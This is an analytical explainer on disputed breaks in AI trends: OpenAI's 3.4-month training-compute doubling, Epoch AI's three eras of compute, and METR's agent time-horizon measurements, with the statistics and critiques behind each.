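# Claimed breaks in AI training-compute and agent task-horizon trends

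## What the two trends measure and what counts as a break

Training compute and the time horizon are two common measures of progress in artificial intelligence. Training compute, an input, is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The time horizon, an output, is the length of the longest task an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task on a computer step by step. Both measures have grown roughly exponentially for years. Analysts have claimed to find trend breaks in both, meaning dates at which the fitted trend changes slope, jumps in level, or does both.

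Three of these claims are in dispute. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, by the AI developer OpenAI, argued that training compute had doubled about every two years until roughly 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, places another split between 2015 and 2016, when a group of very large models began to use more compute than the rest. Epoch AI also claims that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, based on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

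### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) needed to train the final version of a system. It excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments, mainly because researchers seldom report them. Large totals often appear in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

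Many developers don't publish the number, so outsiders have to work it out. One method counts operations from the model's design. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every training example that passes through. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per example, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule for language models:

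compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Training a model with one billion parameters on a single pass through 20 billion tokens (word fragments) therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI took a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, assumed 30% utilisation and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI guessed both the utilisation and the number format, which affects the peak speed.

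The two methods agree closely for well-documented models. OpenAI estimated that AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train, based on its five to six days on two graphics chips, and 0.0054 based on a count of operations. In the five cases where OpenAI published both calculations, the results differ by at most about 40%. Estimates for models with less documentation are less certain. Epoch AI grades its database entries by confidence, and the 90% ranges run from a factor of 3 either way for the best entries to a factor of 31 for the most speculative. Routine assumptions also vary. OpenAI typically assumed 33% utilisation for graphics chips, while Epoch AI in 2022 often assumed 10%, so the same hardware record could yield estimates more than three times apart.

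### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent has a stated chance of success according to a fitted curve. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates where no reliable human time exists.

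Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, then fitted this curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is natural. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is σ(0) = 1/2. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β to 1.

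The 80% horizon follows directly. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and the same agent has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found similar horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with 59 minutes for 50% success and around 15 minutes for 80%. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope β. With h still at 60 minutes, it is under 4 minutes if β = 0.5 and 30 minutes if β = 2. If β changes from one generation of models to the next, the two horizons will grow at different rates, and a break in one may not appear in the other.

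### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every d months equals y₀ × 2^(T/d) after T months. Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ y₀ + T/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. Charts of compute and time horizons therefore use a logarithmic vertical axis, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and any change in the growth rate appears as a bend. Over a year the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/d), or 2^(365/d) if d is in days. The 196-day and 89-day figures below come from METR (2026).

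| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5× | Training compute, 2012 to 2018 |
| 5.7 months | about 4.3× | Training compute, 2012 to 2022, larger dataset |
| 196 days | about 3.6× | 50% time horizon, from 2019 |
| 89 days | about 17× | 50% time horizon, from 2024 |

A speed-up of 40% means the line becomes 1.4 times as steep. This shortens a doubling time of 196 days to 140 days and raises yearly growth from 3.6-fold to about 6-fold.

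If every estimate on a log scale is too high by the same factor, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. Only an error that changes over time can tilt or bend the line, so only such errors matter for a claimed break. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the slope of the horizon trend than in any single model's horizon. All the models face the same tasks, so a set that happens to be easy raises every horizon together. ErnestScribbler (2026) supports them in a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. One possible bias remained untested. If METR's stronger professionals tended to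 get the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length, and that could change the doubling time.

### Kinds of break

Suppose the best horizon is 10 minutes and has been doubling every 196 days. At that rate, it reaches 36 minutes after one year and 2.2 hours after two. If the slope changes so that the horizon doubles every 89 days, it reaches 172 minutes after one year and 49 hours after two. If instead the level jumps, so that the horizon quadruples at once and then continues doubling every 196 days, it reaches 145 minutes after one year and about 9 hours after two.

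After a year, a slope change and a fourfold level jump look nearly the same. The gap between 145 and 172 minutes is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single horizon, which METR describes as often a factor of 2 in both directions. After two years, they differ by more than a factor of five. They also affect forecasts differently, since a level jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount (here 392 days), while a slope change brings each one forward by more than the last.

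In a smooth acceleration, the growth rate rises gradually throughout, so the line on a log chart curves upward along its whole length and there is no specific date when the trend breaks. An analyst who fits two straight segments to such a curve will still get a breakpoint, although nothing in particular happened on that date. For this reason, Epoch AI's analysis of compute data up to May 2024 compared a single exponential with two segments that meet at a kink, two segments that need not meet, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth keeps speeding up.

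Epoch AI describes a fork in 2015 to 2016, which doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Large corporate models appeared with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of others from the same year. Their compute then grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months, compared with 6 for the main trend. Whether the fork exists depends on which models belong to which branch.

Changes in measurement can also shift a trend, even when the models stay the same. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and reported that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days over largely the same models. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The correction changed earlier models' horizons less and tended to raise those of the weakest.

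A task suite can also measure progress unevenly when nobody has changed it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models that improved steadily would therefore show faster horizon growth while crossing that range. The record horizon crossed most of it between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes on the new suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, at 60 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote in November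 that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Telling a break from chance

Two line segments always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom to bend towards the points. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for that freedom. For a curve fitted by least squares it is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between points and curve, and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. A kink adds two parameters, the new slope and the date, and a break with a jump adds a third. As a rough guide, a BIC gap of 2 favours the better curve by odds of about 3 to 1 and a gap of 10 by about 150 to 1. The penalty offers less protection in small samples than the formula suggests. With 11 points, a kink has to cut the squared distances by about 35% to pay for itself. But two extra parameters will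 cut them by some 20% on average even when the points are pure noise around a straight line, and searching for the best date cuts them further.

An out-of-sample test is harder for a curve to pass than an in-sample one, because the curve must predict points that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to the early data, measured their errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure in this expanding-window test was the error over the following six months, and the first window for METR's horizons ended in January 2024. Each fit uses only earlier data, as a real forecast would, so a curve that bends to follow a few stray points tends to predict poorly. Out-of-sample tests can also disagree with BIC. For the largest models from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI found that BIC preferred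 a compute trend with a break, but kept the single exponential because the broken trend was worse at predicting held-out points. (Those points were scattered through the whole period, which makes them easier to predict than future ones.) Because the expanding windows overlap, a series with a dozen points provides only a handful of independent forecasts. The cleanest test of a claimed break uses models released after the claim was made.

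Neither tool can do much about the shortage of data. A compute series has one point per model, and OpenAI's had about 15 points for 2012 to 2018. Horizon trends normally use only record-setting models, those that scored higher than every model before them, and in January 2026 METR had 17 of these on its old suite and 11 on the new one. The points also bunch together in time. In exploratory work that included only two models from 2023, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about six months for 2023 onwards and about three months from the 2024 models alone. They concluded that no extrapolation from so short a period would be robust, so they measured older models too. When Epoch AI searched for breaks in compute, it considered only dates with at least ten points on each side. By that rule, METR had too few record-setting models in January 2026 to test any break date on either suite.

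## The claim that training compute began doubling every 3.4 months in 2012

The 3.4-month figure comes from *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Moore's law, the observation that a chip's computing power doubles about every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. The original post had no figures for AI systems from before 2012, so they claimed only a growth rate, not a break in the trend. OpenAI first claimed a break in November 2019, when it added older systems to the post's chart.

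### How OpenAI built the trend

Amodei and Hernandez picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were published with enough detail to estimate how much. Their chart shows 15 systems, ending with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, programs by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned board games by playing against themselves.

This rule leaves out important work that needed little compute. Amodei and Hernandez listed six such results separately, including the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, slightly less than VGG, a 2014 image-recognition network that is on the chart. The trend therefore describes the largest runs, not typical ones. The selection was also uneven. The chart includes DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days,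 about 200 times less than AlexNet, while a 2014 translation system that used nearly 700 times as much compute as DQN is on the separate list. Including a point as low as DQN near the start of the period makes the fitted line steeper.

Amodei and Hernandez counted operations for most systems, aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3, and confirmed most values with the original researchers. A few values were rougher guesses. For Google's 2016 translation system, they estimated that the research version took about 2.5 petaflop/s-days to train. The production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, but for one pass instead of ten, so it used 10 to 100 times more compute. They multiplied the research figure by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and entered 79 petaflop/s-days.

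A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings (2^18.2 ≈ 300,000), which would take 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later, so the headline figures are consistent. Because the increase is so large, even if the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were wrong by a factor of 3, the doubling time between the two systems would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months.

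Compute grew much less steadily than the single trend line implies. VGG used about 17 times as much compute as AlexNet had two years earlier, which means compute doubled about every 6 months. AlphaGo Zero, three years after VGG, used about 19,000 times as much as VGG, a doubling every 2.6 months. Much of the trend's steepness therefore comes from the second half of the period, where Epoch AI later split the trend in two.

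OpenAI explained the growth by dividing it into four periods. Before 2012, researchers seldom trained on graphics chips (GPUs). From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs and between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large results used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, but the common method of giving each chip different training examples was bringing diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways to use more chips at once, by processing far more examples per step, training thousands of candidate networks to find a good design, and letting game-playing programs learn from their own searches. Google's specialised TPU chips and faster connections between chips also helped.

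Amodei and Hernandez attributed the trend partly to chips that perform more operations per dollar, but mainly to researchers repeatedly finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend. But the largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, compared with a world hardware budget of about $1 trillion a year. They concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

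### The correction from 3.5 to 3.4 months

The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day after the post, preserves the original wording and a chart caption that gives the fitted doubling time as 3.43 months. So the later figure of 3.4 is a more accurate rounding of the same fit.

OpenAI also changed the doubling time it gives for Moore's law, from 18 months in the original version to two years in the current one. This lowered the increase that Moore's law would have produced since 2012 from 12-fold to sevenfold. The Moore's law doubling time went from about 5 times to about 7 times that of the AI trend, almost entirely because of this change.

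### The 2019 addendum

The addendum covers 1959 to 2012, and its chart names eleven older systems. They begin with the Perceptron, an early neural network, and include the backgammon program TD-Gammon and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. The compute used to train these systems doubled about every two years. OpenAI concluded that training compute had two eras, one that roughly tracked Moore's law and a much faster one from 2012 onwards.

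OpenAI called the older systems headline results but stated no rule for choosing them. It left out expert systems, which attracted much of the early investment, because it was tracking the compute used in training. It also warned that the older values were only order-of-magnitude estimates, since many papers omitted details of the computers used. That uncertainty has only a modest effect on the growth rate. A line with a two-year doubling time rises by 26.5 doublings in 53 years, and moving one end of it by a factor of ten changes the doubling time to about 21 or 27 months, depending on the direction.

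The chart's thin coverage is a bigger weakness. The Perceptron is its only system from the first decades of the field, and the next, the speech network NETtalk, dates from the 1980s. OpenAI wrote that "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, seemed to have had little effect on compute, but the chart has no system from the 1970s and so could hardly have shown such an effect in that decade.

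The way OpenAI split the data also fixed the date of the break. The original data began with AlexNet, the added data stopped in 2012, and OpenAI drew one line through each set. It did not report testing a different date or a curve that bends gradually. OpenAI had also chosen the modern systems partly because they used a lot of compute, but it stated no such condition for the older ones. That difference could create an artificial jump in compute where the sets meet, although it would not by itself explain the steep slope after 2012.

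OpenAI described the fast era as running from 2012 "to now", but its newest data points were two years old. Hao (2019), reporting on the addendum for *MIT Technology Review*, noted that the chart omitted AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and the language models BERT and GPT-2. Hao also described the 300,000-fold increase as the growth of the last seven years, but it had taken five. The same increase over seven years would mean a doubling every 4.6 months.

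### Early doubts about how long it could last

Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018), accepted the data but drew the opposite conclusion from the many people who took the rapid growth as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. He argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each increase produced. Suppose an observer in 2018 had attributed six years of progress to 3.6 doublings of compute, the 12-fold increase expected from Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time. There had actually been 18.2 doublings, so each had produced about a fifth as much progress as the observer thought.

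They had also overestimated how long the growth could continue, since faster growth reaches its limits sooner. Garfinkel argued that if compute was a main driver of progress, people should expect progress to slow fairly soon, and at a disappointing level. He pointed out that people usually treat rapidly rising research inputs as a bad sign in other fields, such as drug development. He allowed that AI could be an exception if reaching some threshold of compute, such as that of the human brain, were nearly enough to produce very capable systems. In that case, faster growth would mean reaching the threshold sooner. But he doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for each step of that argument.

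Five months before Garfinkel, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had put numbers on the limits. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Carey assumed that the price of compute falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run then rises by

1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 to 1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 orders of magnitude a year,

which is a tenfold increase every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey gave 1.1 to 1.4 because of a slip in the formula.) He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. A company willing to spend $20 billion could afford a 2,000-fold increase, which would take about 3.5 to 4.2 years. The US government, spending $200 billion or 1% of GDP, could keep up for about 4.5 to 5.5 years. Carey thought that a dramatic fall in hardware prices might add another 3 to 4 years.

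OpenAI was more optimistic. Its co-founder Greg Brockman, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and that compute could increase substantially each year for at least five years. Carey quotes a stronger statement from the same hearing, in which Brockman expected the trend itself to last five years on proven hardware.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, January 2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the trend at then-current cloud prices. It projected that a single model would cost more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026, or by May 2027 if the compute available per dollar doubled every two years. Chip supply was an equally hard limit, since by the end of 2025 one model would need every accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years.

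Spending grew much more slowly than the 3.4-month rate required. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the cost of large-scale training runs grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2015 to 2022, compared with the 0.78 or more in Carey's calculation. The cost arguments ruled out the 3.4-month rate but did not show what rate should replace it. A doubling every six months would have stayed affordable for much longer.

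### How the rate fared on later models

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, appeared in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 550-fold in that time, or about nine doublings. Carey puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, and Lohn and Musser put GPT-3 at 3,640, so the actual increase was about twofold.

In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added estimates for large models released after 2018 to OpenAI's chart and found that record training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten doublings between 2015 and 2018. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

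Commenters challenged an earlier calculation that put AlphaStar's training compute at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15 times AlphaGo Zero's, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. It assumed that 600 agents each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs. Lyzhov replied that the whole training programme lasted 14 days, with new agents branching off from older ones, and that 600 was a count of successive versions. Using figures from DeepMind's later paper, with 12 agents training for 44 days, Lyzhov arrived at 2 × 10^23. A commenter pointed out that Lyzhov had mixed up TPU chips and TPU boards, and corrected the estimate to 6 × 10^22, less than half of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

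Lohn and Musser judged GPT-3 much more leniently. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although they noted that GPT-3 fell below the trend line, which stood at about 20,000 petaflop/s-days on its release date. That is 5.5 times the compute GPT-3 used, which puts GPT-3 about eight months behind the trend. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero instead gives about 1 million petaflop/s-days, more than 280 times what GPT-3 used.

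The two tests differ because they start from different levels. A line doubling every 3.4 months that reaches 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020 passes through about 36 in October 2017, some 50 times below AlphaGo Zero. If AlphaGo Zero was that far above the trend, a pause after it was to be expected, and GPT-3 alone is weak evidence against the rate. Later models are needed to settle the matter. *Slowdown After 2028*, a later forum analysis, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the largest models trained in 2024, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, at possibly 3 × 10^26. The table extends both versions of the trend to these models' release dates, with all compute in petaflop/s-days.

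| Model | Release | Estimated compute | Trend continued from AlphaGo Zero | Lohn and Musser's trend line, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | 1 million | 20,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 230,000 | 1.1 billion | 20 million |
| Grok 3, GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.5 million | 115 billion | 2.2 billion |

Even against the more lenient line, the shortfall grows from a factor of 5.5 for GPT-3 to about 90 for GPT-4 and about 640 for the models of early 2025. The last two rows rest on outside estimates, but even an error of 31 times, the most Epoch AI allows for its most speculative entries, would not close either gap. One commenter on Lyzhov's post had passed on a suggestion that the slowdown might be temporary and partly due to supply disruptions. Growth did recover after GPT-3, with compute doubling about every 5.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is fast but still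 much slower than OpenAI's rate of every 3.4 months.

### Why the speed-up survives the failed rate

The 3.4-month doubling time fit the data for roughly five years, then stopped fitting. The claim that growth sped up holds up much better, because it requires only a rate well above the earlier one. Between AlexNet and the largest models of early 2025, training compute grew about 600-million-fold in 149 months, a doubling every 5.1 months. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4 to 5 times a year up to May 2024, or a doubling every 5.2 to 6 months, in line with its earlier estimate of 5.7 months. All these rates are at least four times as fast as the two-year doubling in OpenAI's older data.

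Better estimates for the older systems could not remove the difference either. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, which is fewer than 59 doublings from a single operation. Even if the Perceptron had needed only one operation in 1959, compute would have doubled about every 11 months on average between then and 2012, twice as long as the average doubling time since. Growth must therefore have accelerated at some point. OpenAI's eleven older systems are too few to determine whether this happened abruptly in 2012 or gradually over the years before.

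## The claim that training compute has passed through three eras

Epoch AI's 2022 paper, by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos, divides the history of training compute into three eras. It covers 123 machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022, far more than OpenAI had. In the first era, before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), compute roughly followed Moore's law. The second began around 2010, when growth sped up. The third, the Large-Scale Era, began in late 2015.

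The second era begins with a change of slope, like the one OpenAI claimed for 2012. The third begins with a second trend that appears above the old one and runs alongside it.

### The dataset and the doubling times

To qualify as a "milestone", a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable product. Citations take years to build up, so the authors relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. They left out a few systems that used extremely little compute for their time.

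They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute. To get 95% intervals, they refitted each line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2. That range matches the differences they had found between methods of estimating compute.

| Group | Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
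| All systems | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale systems | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale systems | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The speed-up around 2010 is well supported. The intervals for the first two eras are far apart, and the result barely changes if the second era starts in 2012, which gives doubling times of 19.6 and 5.7 months. Nineteen systems in 58 years is a small sample, but as with OpenAI's older systems, an error in any one estimate would change the slope only slightly. Epoch AI found no jump in the level of compute at the boundary between the two eras.

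### A second trend above the first

The case for a third era rests on a few systems, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, that used far more compute than anything else of their time. Compute for regular-scale systems kept growing at nearly the earlier pace, doubling every 5.9 months, compared with every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2016. Epoch AI attributed the much larger systems to large corporations, whose budgets let them break away from the old trend. It cited rough outside estimates of training costs: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. But it acknowledged that without inside knowledge it could not tell whether such projects were a separate category or the continuation of a trend.

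A single line fitted to all the systems hides this pattern. The table compares three fits to the same period and shows the compute on each line at its start and end.

| Systems, 2016 to 2022 | Number | Doubling time | Compute in 2016 (FLOP) | Compute in 2022 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 6.7 months | 1 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 months | 3 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^22 |
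| Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 months | 4 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^23 |

Regular-scale systems make up three quarters of the sample, so the pooled line stays close to theirs. On its own, that line shows growth slowing slightly, from a doubling every 5.3 months to one every 6.7. It doesn't show that the largest systems started about 400 times above it and grew more slowly than the rest. According to Epoch AI, mixing the two groups also explains why OpenAI found a faster rate.

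The large-scale group's slower growth is less certain than its higher level of compute. In these fits, its doubling time could be from 7.9 to 25.6 months, and that of the regular-scale group from 4.4 to 7.9 months, so the intervals touch. Epoch AI said that the slowdown might be noise. If it was real, the possible causes they gave were the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting huge models across many chips, and limits on budgets. They also suggested that companies might not be publishing their largest models, which could make growth look slower in the data than it really was.

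### Why the reported gap varies

According to the paper's abstract, the large-scale systems needed 10 to 100 times more compute than the others. In their summary on the forum LessWrong, the authors gave the figure as 100 to 1,000 times. Epoch AI did not explain why the figures differ.

The fitted lines account for both figures. In 2016, the large-scale line is about 1,300 times as high as the regular-scale line (4 × 10^21 against 3 × 10^18). Because the lower line rises faster, the ratio falls to 100 around 2020 and to about 30 by early 2022. The larger figure therefore fits the start of the era, and the smaller figure fits its end. The paper's conclusion supports this reading by saying that the new trend *started* two to three orders of magnitude above the old one.

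The two trends cannot both continue for long, because at the fitted rates they would meet in the late 2020s, when an ordinary milestone system would need as much compute as a flagship. So either the Large-Scale Era was temporary or at least one of the slopes was wrong.

### Sorting systems by size

Epoch AI assigned systems to the large-scale group by comparing each one with its contemporaries:

Z = (log C − m) / s

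Here C is the system's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among systems published within two years of it. From the start of the third era, any system with a Z of at least 0.76 counted as large-scale. But the authors chose this threshold to reproduce a selection they had already made by eye.

The threshold is fairly low. The pooled fit implies a scatter of roughly 1.3 orders of magnitude around the trend, so a system could qualify with about ten times the typical compute of systems from around the same time.

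This creates a risk of circular reasoning. If an analyst sorts systems by size, the top group will be larger whether or not it is a separate population. If all the systems from 2016 to 2022 had come from a single population, with log compute following a bell curve around one rising trend, about 22% of them would still have exceeded the threshold. Those systems would have averaged 1.34 standard deviations above the trend, and the rest 0.39 below it. With a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, the two groups would have differed by a factor of roughly 170.

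The real data look much like this. In one version of the analysis, 20 of 83 systems (24%) were large-scale. The gap between the fitted lines falls from a factor of 1,300 to a factor of 30, averaging about 200 on a log scale. Sorting alone would produce a gap about that large, so its typical size is not evidence of a second population.

Sorting also makes the lines fit better. The pooled line explains 33% of the variation in log compute, while the regular-scale line explains 48% within its own group. Cutting the top 22% off a single bell curve would raise the 33% to about 47%.

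Another reason Epoch AI treated the large-scale trend as separate was that the regular-scale trend continued smoothly through 2016. The earlier line ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, where the later regular-scale line starts. But Epoch AI removed the largest systems only from the later period, which lowers the later line. With those systems included, the later line starts at 1 × 10^19 FLOP, about three times higher, though that gap is small compared with the scatter in the data.

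By contrast, the sorting does not explain the large-scale group's slower growth. The threshold rises with the average of the surrounding years, so if the spread of the data had stayed the same, the group would have grown as fast as the whole field. Its slower growth means that the spread narrowed, although the sample is too small to rule out chance.

### The dispute on LessWrong

The AI researcher Stella Biderman, who posts as StellaAthena, made a similar objection when the authors presented their work on the forum. She called the distinction suspicious and said they seemed to have given a different label to a handful of the most expensive models from each year. She asked why Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch Transformers, all language models from 2020 and 2021, were not in the large-scale group. She also thought a slightly different sample of papers could lead to wildly different conclusions,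 since the authors had left out a lot of research, including work aimed at small models. Another commenter, A Ray, thought the authors had made some effort to distinguish the eras, but agreed that the four models fitted better in the large-scale group.

Sevilla replied that suspicion was reasonable but stood by the distinction. He argued that companies abruptly raised their budgets for certain flagship models around 2016. He wrote that a single trend that grew very fast until 2017 and then slowed was "not an entirely unreasonable interpretation", but that it explained the sudden jumps around 2016 less well. He called the method for selecting large-scale models "half intuition and half convenience". Although the large-scale group had only about 20 systems, he listed 13 that could reasonably go in either group, including three of Biderman's four examples.

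Sevilla said that the sample could not feasibly cover every important system, and that trying different exclusions had not changed the conclusions much. The choice of papers still affects the third era more than the second, because Z depends on which other systems are in the dataset. Adding many small recent models would lower the local average and increase the spread, which could move borderline systems across the threshold.

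Sevilla conceded that the paper should have been clearer about the effect of the threshold. The authors then added an analysis of lower thresholds, and he reported that the results were similar whichever threshold they used. The table shows their results and the number of large-scale systems that a single bell curve would produce.

| Threshold (Z) | Large-scale systems, out of 83 | Expected from one bell curve | Regular-scale doubling time | Large-scale doubling time |
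|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 19 | 6.0 months | 10.3 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 23 | 6.0 months | 10.7 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 24 | 6.7 months | 11.6 months |

The doubling times are stable, so the slopes don't depend on a few borderline decisions. This doesn't resolve Biderman's main objection, because every threshold sorts the systems by size. If there were two distinct populations, few systems should lie between them, and moving the threshold a little should hardly change the groups. Instead, the large-scale group grew by 60%. Twelve systems lie between 0.54 and 0.76, where a single bell curve would put about six, so the data are dense around the supposed boundary.

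### Records and fields of research

The paper's analysis of models that set a record for compute is a better test because it doesn't rely on the threshold. The fitted line for records from 2009 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The next line, which leaves out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, starts at 1 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 300 times higher. Compute doubled every 7.2 months before the jump and every 7.5 months after it.

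This is a jump in the level of training compute, with almost no change in the growth rate. At the old rate, a 300-fold increase would have taken about five years. The jump lasted, since the second line runs until 2022 and reaches 10^24 FLOP. If AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included, the later doubling time rises to 8.5 months, so part of the apparent slowdown comes from these two very large systems near the start of the period.

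The evidence is still thin, with only seven records before the jump and nine after it. Epoch AI itself warned against fitting trends to records, since a few outliers can dominate them, and one project that uses an unusual amount of compute is enough to create a jump.

The authors also grouped the systems by field. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 6.0 months in computer vision, every 4.8 months in language and every 6.8 months in a mixed group of smaller fields. They judged the trends in vision and language fairly consistent over time, but found no consistent trend in games. For games, the central estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months, with an interval so wide that it included a decline in compute. The first large-scale systems played Go, so the third era began in the field with the least regular compute trend.

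### What became of the third era

Some later work kept the large-scale group. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to it in a study of training costs, though with only six systems. Heim, then a research fellow at Epoch AI, described the separate trend again in a summary published in May 2023 but based on work from 2022. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI calls the three eras "one of the more speculative contributions", acknowledges that the threshold is debatable and directs readers to a newer analysis.

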